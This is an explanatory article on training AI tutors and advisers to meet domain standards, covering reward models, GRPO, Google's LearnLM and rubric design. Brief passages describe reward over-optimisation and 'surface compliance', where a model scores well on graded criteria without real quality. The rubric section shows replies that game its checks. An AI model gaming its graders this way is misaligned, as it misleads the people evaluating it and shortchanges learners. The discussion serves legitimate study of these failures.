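# Aligning AI systems to the standards of a domain, such as good teaching

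## Why helpfulness and harmlessness are not enough for a tutor

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to act as assistants partly from people's judgments of their answers. Those judgments mostly concern general qualities, such as whether an answer is helpful, true and harmless. Some jobs have standards that these qualities don't cover. For example, a good tutor holds back an answer the student could reach alone, and a good clinician gets the urgent decision right before adding anything else. A *domain standard* is what counts as doing well in a particular role or field. To train a model to meet one, developers have to decide what the standard is, write it as criteria, turn the criteria into a training signal, and check whether the trained model meets the standard or has only learned to score well.

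A student who adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. In *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, Gabriel, Coché and colleagues (2013) tested 439 Belgian pupils aged about ten to twelve. The pupils seemed to grasp a fraction as part of a whole but had trouble calculating with fractions. The researchers give the same mistake, 1/4 + 1/2 = 2/6, as a typical error and trace it to "whole number bias", the habit of treating a fraction as two separate whole numbers.

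Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. A tutor could tell her that fractions need a common denominator, rewrite the sum as 3/6 + 2/6 and give the answer, 5/6. Or the tutor could ask her whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than 1/2. It is smaller, so she added something to a half and got less than a half. If she sees that, she has a reason to distrust her method, which would otherwise give her another wrong answer on the next sum.

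### Why the worked solution tends to win

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known general standard for assistants. It called a system aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Both fraction replies are honest and harmless, so helpfulness has to decide between them. The paper's definition of helpfulness favors a direct answer, because it says the assistant should attempt the task or answer the question "as concisely and efficiently as possible". The assistant may ask follow-up questions when it needs more information, but a tutor also asks questions to make the student think. In the paper's interface, people saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. Someone comparing the fraction replies under that instruction would naturally pick 5/6.

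Helpfulness can reasonably be taken to include learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which counts the framework of helpfulness and harmlessness among the most influential of its time, notes that it rests on a broader idea of promoting human interests, and understanding fractions is surely one of those. But a rater who judges a single reply cannot see what the student does three turns later. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that ratings of single replies therefore penalise a tutor for withholding information, or for asking a question that helps only later. They add that the text models first learn from is already full of questions followed directly by answers. Their title comes from learning science and refers to the difficulty of giving students enough help to keep them from struggling without doing the work for them.

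Logs from a real course fit this account. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) graded 14,637 model replies to 203 university students on a five-level scale of how directly each reply helped. More than 95% were graded "Explaining" or "Solving". This alone does not prove harm, because the level of help added little to predictions of later exam results once the researchers accounted for students' prior achievement and behaviour in the dialogue. Pisan (2026) summarises stronger evidence from a randomised study in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*. Students with an unguarded chatbot did better while practising but worse on a later test without it, while a version that guided them with questions kept the practice gain and removed the later loss.

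A tutor should sometimes give a direct answer when a student asks for a short factual one. For this reason, *FairTutor* (2026), which introduces a test set for AI tutors, marks down evasive replies as well as leaked answers.

Developers' general aims have also widened since 2021. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook whose latest edition dates from November 2026, describes training after the first stage as now covering many more goals than the original idea of alignment, including correct answers to checkable problems, the use of software tools and a deliberately designed character. But human preferences are still used in this training, and how they are used explains much of its effect on a tutor.

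### From paired comparisons to a score

Lambert describes preference training in three steps. Developers first train a model on example conversations until it can follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Finally, they train the first model, called the *policy*, to produce responses that receive a high score, or *reward*, from the reward model.

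The second step needs a way to get from choices to scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(a rater picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so equal scores give one half, and adding ten points to both changes nothing. If raters pick the worked solution over the question three times in four, the formula fits when the solution scores about 1.1 points higher (the natural logarithm of 3). Developers adjust the reward model over the whole set of comparisons until its score gaps make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model can then score responses nobody has rated.

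The formula gives the same gap of 1.1 whether every rater wavers, choosing the solution three times in four, or three raters in four always choose the solution and the fourth, a teacher, always chooses the question.

*MathTutorBench* (2025) tests whether reward models built on ordinary chat preferences recognize good teaching. It pairs replies that novice tutors wrote to students who had made mistakes with versions that expert teachers had revised. Novices tended to give the correct answer, while experts gave hints or asked the student to say more about the faulty step. Two reward models that did well on general chat comparisons scored the expert's version above the novice's only slightly more often than chance. A small model trained on teaching preferences did so 84% of the time.

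That 84% is probably inflated. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, point out that many of the novice replies contain little more than "try again", which makes the expert's version easy to spot. On their own 414 pairs of tutor replies, a general reward model agreed with human choices 64% of the time and their best tutoring model 74%, although the tutoring model was a fraction of the size. Their four annotators held degrees in computer science or language processing and were not recruited as teachers. So there is decent evidence that general reward models are poor at evaluating tutoring, but only indirect evidence that ordinary raters and teachers would disagree over the same two replies.

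Current models can tutor, as the title of *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) suggests, but the paper also found their replies longer, harder to read and more polite than those of expert tutors. Raters may have contributed to the length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency for longer answers to look more helpful among the common errors in preference data.

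### Training on the score

In the third step, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Much of the research on tutors uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses. GRPO takes each response's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

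Suppose the policy produces four replies to the fractions student. A full worked solution scores 3, two shorter solutions score 2 each, and the question about 2/5 and 1/2 scores 1. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the full solution gets a weight of +1.4, the two shorter solutions get zero, and the question gets −1.4. Every word of a reply gets that reply's weight. After enough rounds, the policy stops asking the question. If all four replies had been solutions, the algorithm would only have sorted better solutions from worse ones, because it can only reinforce what the policy already sometimes produces.

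Older methods trained another network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline against which to compare each response. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory. It still limits how much any one update can favour a response and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy. Each sample can also be a whole conversation instead of a single reply. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had their tutor hold eight complete conversations with a simulated student about each problem, and scored each conversation once, at the end. Training can then at least reward a tutor's question for what happens several turns later.

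The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, no matter what produces it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize for it. Lambert writes that in this kind of training, the reward usually keeps climbing while real quality rises for a time and then falls. One experiment he reports split a set of human preferences in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained the policy against the first model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer appeared on the second, although both had learned from the same kind of data. A tutor's reward can diverge from the quality of its teaching in the same way. Later sections cover surface compliance, where a model meets the criteria as graded but lacks the quality they were meant to capture.

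### Where one number loses something

A preference is "non-scalar" when reducing it to a single number (a scalar) loses information. This can happen at three points in the process.

The earliest problem is in the preference labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses a chatbot reply that declined to give a strong opinion on whether Kanye West is a good role model. It received scores of 87 and 54, which are both defensible because the reply can be read as balanced or as evasive. The average, 70.5, reflects neither reading. The paper distinguishes such ambiguous cases from noise, where a rater has no real opinion and the scores swing from 10 to 100. It proposes discarding the noise and asking about the ambiguous cases more carefully. A tutor's question is open to the same kind of split, since one reader finds it patient and another finds it unhelpful. *Deep Reinforcement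 Learning* adds that labels shift with the rater's expertise and instructions, and that some tasks may have no single correct preference.

Even if the labels are sound, someone still has to choose the rule that ranks the responses. Petukhova and Kochmar began with a *weighted sum*, which adds up points for each desirable feature, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Locating the student's mistake was worth 1 point, and an encouraging tone was worth 0.05. In one dialogue, a student had answered 99 for 6 × 9 + 2. A reply that explained the order of operations and told the student to multiply first scored the maximum of 4.55. The annotators preferred the reply "Great try! What was your first step?", which scored 3.30.

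After discussion, the annotators agreed on a ranked list instead. Factual correctness came first, followed by pointing to the mistake, guiding the student step by step, addressing the core misunderstanding, withholding the final answer, and clarity. Taken strictly, this is a *lexicographic order*, in which a lower criterion matters only between replies that are equal on every higher one. The list fits the example of the 99 only if "What was your first step?" counts as an implicit pointer to the mistake, which the guidelines allow. The list also makes an exception once hints have failed, when giving the solution becomes the better choice.

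Criteria can also stay in ordinary language. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) let a teacher or developer write the behaviour they wanted as an instruction, such as not revealing the answer, though raters' judgments of how well replies followed the instructions were still used to train a reward model. A more structured form is the *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a response. A language model acting as the *judge* decides whether the response meets each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, argues that single overall scores hide the different considerations behind a judgment, and that separate criteria at least make it possible to see where a response fell short.

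Most training algorithms, however, require a single number. GRPO and its close relatives differ in how they set the baseline and limit each update, but all start from a reward. Some reward models score every step of a response, but each step still gets a single number. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, learns from pairs of responses without a reward model, but someone must still say which response in each pair is better overall.

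A developer who has several verdicts on each reply needs an *aggregation* rule to turn them into one signal. Suppose a rubric has four criteria: the reply must be correct, be kind, be clear, and leave the answer to the student. The worked solution to 1/2 + 1/3 meets the first three. A curt, slightly clumsy version of the question meets only the first and the last. If each criterion is worth a point, the solution scores three and the question two, so GRPO makes solutions more likely. If giving away the answer cancels all other credit, the solution scores zero and the question still scores two, so GRPO makes questions more likely, even though the judge's verdicts are the same.

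## Deciding what the standard is and who sets it

Before training starts, someone has to settle the teaching question of whether a tutor that gives away the answer should get credit for anything else it does well. A developer can train the model to meet one fixed definition of good teaching, or to follow whatever standard a teacher or school states. Google tried the first approach in May 2024 and had switched to the second by December.

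### Five principles that can pull apart

Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, describe the first attempt, a version of Google's Gemini model called LearnLM-Tutor. To work out what good tutoring is, the team held workshops in Britain with 60 learners and 34 educators, interviewed teachers and reviewed the research. They settled on five principles from learning science, the study of how people learn:

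- Encourage active learning. The student should discuss, practise or make something with the material instead of only taking it in.
- Manage cognitive load, the amount a student has to hold in mind at once. The tutor should structure information well, split it into manageable pieces and present it in more than one form.
- Deepen metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which helps students carry a skill over to new settings.
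- Stimulate curiosity and motivation.
- Adapt to the learner, by finding out where the student stands and what she wants, and planning a way from one to the other.

Few teachers would object to any of these principles, but two of them can call for different replies to the same student. Suppose the fractions student, asked whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than 1/2, says she doesn't know how to compare them. To encourage active learning, the tutor would let her find out, perhaps by shading two strips of paper. But she now can't compare fractions or add them, so a tutor trying to limit cognitive load would tell her that 2/5 is smaller and let her get back to the sum. She would then lose some of the work that might have made her doubt her method. Adapting to the learner doesn't settle the choice, because it requires the tutor to pay attention to her but doesn't specify what to do next. A teacher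 would probably decide by how tired or discouraged she seemed.

The rubric that Google's team later used contains the same tension. One criterion is that the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly", and another is that it "does not withhold information unproductively", so the standard depends on what counts as "too quickly" and "unproductively".

LearnLM-Tutor may have run into this kind of conflict. Workshop participants had complained about long blocks of text, so the team shortened its replies to about 298 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 423 for an ordinary Gemini model with tutoring instructions. Expert raters found LearnLM-Tutor better at engaging students but apparently less encouraging, though the drop in encouragement was not statistically significant. The team also had another possible explanation for the drop, which was that LearnLM-Tutor had never been trained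 on human preferences.

Research on learning doesn't yet show how to resolve such conflicts. As Jurenka and colleagues explain, some findings hold up well across studies, but many experiments use small groups of similar students in one narrow setting. Details such as the time between practice sessions or the ratio of examples to questions can also combine in a vast number of ways. The literature doesn't supply the precise list of goals that training requires.

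The LearnLM-Tutor team tried describing good tutoring in a prompt but concluded that "most pedagogy is too nuanced to be explained with prompting". They therefore trained the model on example conversations, including some they wrote with teachers to show every behaviour they wanted.

### Letting the teacher state the standard

Seven months later, Google's team had changed its mind after hearing from schools, companies and government agencies about its first report and holding more than 20 follow-up interviews. *LearnLM* concludes that ideal tutoring is "prohibitively difficult to define" across so many ages, subjects, languages, cultures and philosophies of teaching. Behaviour that suits one setting may be wrong in another. Developers of teaching products most wanted a model that would follow an instruction such as "do not give away the answer" even when a student tried to get round it. *TeachLM*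 (2025), which describes another effort to train models for education, notes that Google's team chose to focus on following instructions while acknowledging the shortcomings of prompting.

The new method relies on *system instructions*, which a developer or teacher writes before the conversation begins and which take precedence over what the user types. Each training conversation opened with a different system instruction describing the teaching that followed. Some instructions were hard constraints, such as not revealing the answer, while others, such as using a motivating tone, left more to judgment.

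The instructions had to be specific, because vague ones taught the model to ignore them. In this stage of training, the model learns to predict what the tutor writes next. If "You are a helpful tutor" appears above one conversation in which the tutor asks questions and another in which the tutor explains, it doesn't help the model predict which kind of reply is coming, so the model learns to ignore it. "Ask one question at a time and let the student find the mistake" does help, provided it appears only above conversations where the tutor does that. Training on both examples and raters' judgments worked much better than training on examples alone, because the judgments captured fine differences in how a tutor can interpret an instruction over a long conversation.

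The team also changed when the training happened. They had trained LearnLM-Tutor separately, after Gemini's general training was over. A model trained that way can lose other skills, and its advantage shrinks as general models improve. An earlier version had far outperformed its base model, PaLM 2, but LearnLM-Tutor's lead over a well-prompted Gemini 1.0 was much smaller. So for LearnLM, the team mixed its teaching data into Gemini's post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The specific instructions made this possible. Without them, the data would have shown the model answering a question directly in one conversation and holding back in the next, with nothing to explain the difference.

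The drawback is that a model trained this way teaches only when someone tells it to. A student who pastes her homework into an ordinary chatbot hasn't told it to teach, and the students who most need that instruction are probably the least likely to write it.

### What the experts preferred

To test LearnLM, the team wrote 49 scenarios. Each specified a subject, a student's goal and personality, a plan for the conversation and the tutor's system instructions. In one, a student wants a quick fix for a Python program that miscounts letters, and the tutor is instructed not to hand over the code. Experienced tutors with advanced degrees played the student, first with one model and then with another, without knowing which was which. A second pool of experts then provided 10,192 assessments of the 2,360 conversations.

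The second pool preferred LearnLM by 31% over OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11% over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale, not the percentage of experts who preferred LearnLM. If "much better" counts as 100%, 31% is close to "slightly better" and 11% is about a third of that. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative about the method because Google built LearnLM from that model, so the difference reflects the added teaching data.

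The people who had played the students saw less of a difference. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either of the other two models. One complained that it was "too reticent to help by giving answers" to a student who clearly needed them. A smaller study on medical education had a similar result. Eighteen medical students acted out 50 scenarios and had no decisive preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while nine physician educators consistently preferred LearnLM. The people playing students in the main study were themselves experienced tutors, so playing the role seems to have been enough to change what they valued.

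The evaluation also brought back some of the fixed standard that the training had avoided. *LearnLM* presents its method as free of any particular definition of pedagogy, but the experts graded each conversation on 29 criteria, most of them grouped under the five principles. In *Evidence-Based Exemplar*, a one-page statement of its approach, Google says it measures the model against the principles and also wants it to adapt to different teachers' frameworks. These aims can conflict unless the principles are broad enough to cover anything a reasonable teacher might ask for. For example, a teacher might reasonably want ten minutes of brisk multiplication drill, and a model that followed her instructions perfectly could still get a low mark for stimulating curiosity.

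These results describe models from the autumn of 2024, all of which newer ones have replaced. Google added some of the teaching data to Gemini 2.0 that December, and its *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* describes how the company built LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5 in 2025. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), educators compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts who read the conversations preferred Gemini in 73.2% of the match-ups that had a winner. But when educators played students and said which model had better helped them reach their learning goal, Gemini tied with ChatGPT-4o. One of them wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but called it a poor tutor. These comparisons didn't measure learning, which Google and the education company Eedi later studied in British classrooms in *AI tutoring can safely and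 effectively support students* (2025).

More recent Gemini models still build on this work, according to *The learner who does not learn* (2026), which tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for that reason. In November 2026, Google announced that it was bringing Guided Learning to every Google Classroom worldwide. The feature leads students through a problem with step-by-step questions instead of giving them the answer (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Schools will also get an on/off switch for AI (Jiang, 2026, *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*). Google has chosen the style of teaching, so a fixed standard has returned, at least as a default. Many schools may decide little more than whether to use it.

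### Why a teacher's instruction might outrank a student's wish

A model that follows system instructions gives the teacher's wishes priority over the student's. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend a similar position on philosophical grounds, arguing that an AI system should be aligned with the norms of its social role rather than with its users' preferences.

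They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that these preferences change with time and setting. The fractions student may want the answer tonight and also want to understand fractions by exam day. A tutor that aims to satisfy her preferences has to choose between these, and the preferences don't determine which to serve. Other preferences come from habit or pressure, or would harm someone else if satisfied. Deciding which preferences to serve therefore requires some further standard.

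Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then point out that ordinary preference training already depends on such a standard. A rater comparing two replies is usually judging how helpful or truthful each one is, rather than which would improve her own life, so her choices are evidence about what helpfulness or truthfulness requires. If this is right, developers can keep the same training method and change the standard that raters apply. LearnLM's developers did roughly this when they had raters judge replies against a teacher's instructions.

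The standard depends on the system's role. A system with a narrow job should meet the norms of that job, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant respects the user's autonomy but may sometimes put her deeper values ahead of her immediate request. The people with a stake in the system should negotiate the norms. More demanding versions of the view also require that nobody affected has reasonable grounds to reject them.

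They still accept a single reward number where people readily trade one value against another. One of their examples is solving maths homework, where someone might weigh correctness against length. That seems fair for a system whose job is to solve the homework, but when a system uses the homework to teach, teachers and students may disagree about those weights.

A defender of preferences can reasonably reply that a tutor should serve what the student would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. For a student who wants to pass the exam, this standard leads to much the same tutoring as the tutor's role does, since she would prefer the hint if she knew that the bare answer would leave her stuck later. The two standards differ for a student who knows all this and still doesn't care about fractions. Serving her informed preference means giving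 her 5/6, while a classroom tutor's role still includes trying to teach her.

### Who speaks for the role?

Appealing to the role of a tutor settles little if people disagree about what tutors should do. Teachers disagree with each other, and parents, exam boards and students also have a stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that giving more weight to the people a system affects most may often be better, partly because they tend to know more about its effects. This is hard to apply to teaching, because the student is the person most affected but may be badly placed to tell whether she is learning. Jurenka and colleagues warn that easy access to expert-looking answers can give students an illusion of mastery. Comparing possible raters, they note that learners cannot always judge teaching or accuracy, and that educators' judgments of teaching are the most valid.

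Educators can also be wrong. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) argues that the preferences of people who aren't students are an incomplete proxy for students' growth, and reports that models may reproduce the language of good teaching without the features that cause learning. Judging teaching by its results would still require someone to choose which results count, since a method that raises marks on next month's test might also put students off mathematics for good.

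The negotiation that the philosophical argument calls for has hardly begun. Google's 2024 workshops included learners, but all in one country, and the team acknowledged that people elsewhere probably see AI in education differently. The team also revised parts of its first report in November 2025 after comments from three learning scientists outside the company. But Google still wrote the rubric and picked the scenarios. Arizona State University's *Future-Proofing Human Flourishing* (2026), written with the EDSAFE AI Alliance, proposes a non-commercial framework for auditing AI systems against the learning sciences. This would take some of the decision away from the companies, though it might mostly give it to a different group of experts.

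Instruction following doesn't require a single standard, because each teacher can decide for her own class. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' preference for many systems with many standards over one standard for everyone. But they also want the standard justified to everyone it affects, and a student has no say in a system instruction she may never see. Instruction following also offers limited protection against bad teaching, since a model that reliably follows a teacher's instructions will follow poor ones too.

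The LearnLM scenarios treat a learner who just wants the answer differently depending on the setting. In a classroom, the tutor should follow the teacher's or school's instructions whatever the student says. When someone is studying alone, the tutor should still try to follow its instructions but has leeway to defer to the learner. This division seems sensible, because a teacher sets homework for a purpose and has some authority over how students do it, while an adult studying alone has set her own goal and can change it. It works less well when the model can't identify the situation. Someone who asked for Spanish lessons last week may be at a ticket counter today and need one phrase, and a tutor that replied with a question wouldn't give her what she needs.

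The norms of good human tutoring may need changing before they suit an AI tutor. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* observes that leading a student through an argument by questions works partly because of trust and respect between student and teacher. Students tend to treat interactions with an AI system as more transactional, so they may be less willing to put up with the questions and quicker to look for a shortcut. A student whose AI tutor won't give her the answer can usually get it from another chatbot. The paper suggests developing new teaching techniques for AI.

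### Where the standard is more settled

Standards are much more settled in emergency medicine than in teaching. If an adult collapses and isn't breathing normally, a bystander should call for help and start chest compressions at 100 to 120 a minute, according to resuscitation guidelines that professional bodies publish and revise. Nearly everyone involved wants to keep the patient alive, and doctors often find out within minutes or days whether the treatment worked. Teachers don't all agree on what a lesson is for, and they may wait months to learn whether students remember it.

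A developer of an emergency adviser could therefore fix much of the definition in advance. The adviser should explain chest compressions first, even to a bystander who would rather talk about what caused the collapse, and few people would say this disrespects his preferences. Some questions stay open. For example, a competent adult can refuse treatment, and doctors can disagree about who should get the last intensive-care bed. But people agree enough about what comes first for the developer to make it a requirement.

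Agreement on a standard depends on the AI's role rather than the subject. When a medical student practises handling an emergency with an AI tutor, good teaching may mean waiting while she works out the next step, but that delay could kill a real patient. A model used for both teaching and emergency advice has to identify whether it is teaching or advising to apply the right standard.

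## Writing criteria that a judge can apply

After choosing a standard, a developer has to turn it into questions about individual replies. A judge can't reliably tell whether a reply "encourages active learning", but it can probably tell whether the tutor stated the final answer. However, this narrower question leaves out most of what encouraging active learning involves.

### From principles to questions

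Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, worked through this step for tutors who reply to a student's mistake in maths. They began with four principles that largely overlap with Google's five, and asked what each would look like in the tutor's next reply. Active learning became keeping the answer back and offering guidance. Adapting to the student became noticing the mistake, locating it and staying consistent with what the student had said. Motivation became a clear next step, an encouraging tone and a natural style. The full list has eight dimensions, each with a label that a good reply should receive:

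| Dimension | Question | Desired label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Has the tutor recognized a mistake in the student's response? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does the reply point accurately to a genuine mistake and its location? | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does the reply state the final answer, even a wrong one? | No |
| Providing guidance | Does the reply give help that is accurate and to the point, for instance a hint, an explanation or an example? | Yes |
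| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
| Coherence | Is the reply logically consistent with the student's previous responses? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is the reply encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does the reply sound natural rather than robotic? | Yes |

Four annotators applied these questions to 1,596 replies from human tutors and seven language models. Novice human tutors withheld the answer in 80% of their replies, but only 12% of their replies gave proper guidance, and fewer than 2% made the next step clear. GPT-4 gave proper guidance in 76% of its replies but revealed the answer in about 47%. A reply could do both, because an explanation that ends in the answer still counts as guidance.

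The guidance question also has to cover metacognition and managing cognitive load, and it covers neither very well. It doesn't address whether the explanation came in manageable pieces or whether the student could use the idea on another problem.

The choice of desired label also matters. Only 16% of replies from Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best tutors on most other dimensions, had an encouraging tone, which was the desired label. If neutral replies had also counted, every tutor would have scored 100%. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applied the same dimensions to a programming course at Berkeley and accepted a neutral tone. Both of its tutors scored 100%, so the criterion did not help compare them.

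### Choices in writing a criterion

All eight questions are general, so a judge can ask them about any reply to any mistake. A criterion can also be written for a single prompt, such as "the reply gets the student to compare 2/5 with 1/2". In *RubricRAG* (2026), criteria that people wrote for a specific query distinguished the good answer in a pair better than broader criteria did. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), raters of medical consultations agreed moderately to strongly on rubrics written for each case, but poorly on some universal criteria, such as whether the doctor explained information clearly. Specificity probably doesn't explain that whole gap, because it is harder to agree on clarity than on whether someone asked about chest pain. Specific criteria can also rule out other good ways to teach. A tutor who asks the student to shade two strips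 of paper would fail the criterion about comparing 2/5 with 1/2, though the lesson might be just as good.

A judge can answer a criterion with yes or no, or with a grade. Chen and colleagues call a criterion "atomic" when the judge has to decide only whether something is true of a response, not to what degree. Google's criterion that a tutor "does not give away answers too quickly" is a matter of degree, but a developer could split it into yes-or-no questions: Does the reply state 5/6? Does it rewrite the sum as 3/6 + 2/6? Does it name 6 as the common denominator? A judge can answer each of these easily, but someone who understands teaching still has to decide which of these steps gives away too much.

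Some criteria matter more than others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each criterion "essential" or "additional". A response that fails an essential criterion earns nothing, however many additional ones it meets. The judge can also give half credit where it has to interpret the text.

A criterion can also deduct points for something wrong. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has many such criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used its rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries of health information, and about 30% of the criteria in that set described content to avoid. Penalties can catch faults that criteria rewarding merits would miss, but a judge may apply them badly. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained without penalties scored 66.2 on HealthBench, while one trained with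 them scored 63.2. They attributed the difference to the judge's low accuracy when applying negative criteria.

Finally, a program can check some criteria, while others need a reader. A program takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, and confident phrasing doesn't affect it. Yu and colleagues, who train models on questions about images, take extra steps to use programs. A model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. The model isn't shown the correct value, so it can't copy it. They don't use a program to check a model's opinion. If a model has judged "the man is wearing a red hat" to be true, having a program confirm the word "true" doesn't make that judgment more reliable.

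Li and colleagues also set out rules for a good rubric. Each criterion should test one thing, overlap with no other, avoid vague words and depend on evidence a grader can observe. Three or more graders using the rubric should give highly consistent scores. Li and colleagues recommend between 3 and 25 criteria, although their own rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30.

### A rubric for the fractions mistake

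Here is a rubric for the tutor's next reply to the student who thinks 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Each criterion is worth one point, but a reply that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

| | Criterion | Type | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything the reply states about the maths is correct. | Essential | Judge |
| 2 | The reply does not contain 5/6 or an equal fraction such as 10/12. | Essential | Program |
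| 3 | The reply tells the student that 2/5 is wrong or gives her a way to find out. | Essential | Judge |
| 4 | The reply addresses her adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. | Additional | Judge |
| 5 | The reply asks her to do one specific thing next. | Additional | Judge |
| 6 | The reply is no longer than 60 words. | Additional | Program |

The rubric rules out some bad replies. A full worked solution scores zero because it contains 5/6. "Good try, have another go" also scores zero, because it doesn't clearly tell her that 2/5 is wrong or help her find out.

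The question from the start, "Is 2/5 bigger or smaller than 1/2?", scores five. It fails only the fourth criterion, because it challenges her answer without mentioning how she got it.

Another tutor might write: "Nearly! But you can't add the tops and bottoms separately. What is the smallest number that 2 and 3 both divide into?" This reply scores six. If the student answers 6 and follows the next two instructions, she will reach 5/6 without finding out why her own method fails. That may be fine for a student who knows about common denominators and slipped. But the reply gets the same score if she doesn't know about them, because the rubric's criteria apply only to the reply.

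A third reply could tell her that her method doesn't work, rewrite the sum as 3/6 + 2/6, tell her to add only the top numbers and ask what she gets. It also scores six. The program finds no 5/6, although she only has to add 3 and 2. The program would also miss "five sixths" written out in words.

A developer could repair some of this by adding a criterion that the reply must leave more than one step to the student, which a judge could probably apply. A criterion that the reply must give her a reason to distrust her method would come closest to the purpose. It is much harder to apply, because the judge would have to predict what a ten-year-old will make of a question, and two experienced teachers might disagree. A rubric for one reply can't check whether the tutor follows up well when she says "bigger", however it is worded.

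### Having experts write the criteria

HealthBench is the best-known example of expert-written criteria. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. Most criteria each apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many, such as whether the response refers an emergency to the right care. To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met these 34 criteria, which produced 60,896 verdicts.

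Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed those verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians who graded the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. Doctors seem to broadly agree on what an emergency adviser should do first, but people who agree on a standard can still disagree about whether a particular response meets it.

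Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%, and nearly all the rest depended on the individual case. Physicians disagreed mostly about responses that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. They were also more likely to disagree when the conversation left out relevant information or contained an ambiguous phrase, while real uncertainty in the medicine made no difference. Writing fuller scenarios should therefore reduce disagreement a little, though missing information explained only about 3% of it.

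Expert criteria are expensive, and they tend to describe what the experts hoped to see. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that rubrics written in advance cover much less of what a response should avoid. A physician, for example, can't easily list every odd thing a model might learn to do in training.

### Having models write them

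Li and colleagues had models write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts, far more than HealthBench covers. First, a model drafts criteria from the prompt and a *reference answer*, because criteria written from the prompt alone tend to be generic. A model then merges drafts from several different models, so that the rubric doesn't depend on one model's habits. Finally, a model examines two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how efficiently the code handles unusual inputs. Without this last stage, strong models would meet nearly every criterion, and the scores would no longer distinguish their responses.

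The extra stages helped modestly. A model trained on rubrics from a single direct request scored 60.9 on HealthBench, while one trained on rubrics from the full method scored 66.2. Adding a stage of training on selected good answers raised the score to 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. But the base model had only 14 billion parameters, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers, the same recipe scored 58.5 to GPT-5's 85.7. So the HealthBench result is better evidence that the model learned to write answers that meet medical rubrics than that it knows more medicine than GPT-5.

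Model-written criteria cost much less to produce, but the grading takes a lot of compute. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, so grading them on 30 criteria took 240 verdicts per prompt. The researchers didn't use the largest judge they tested because it was too slow.

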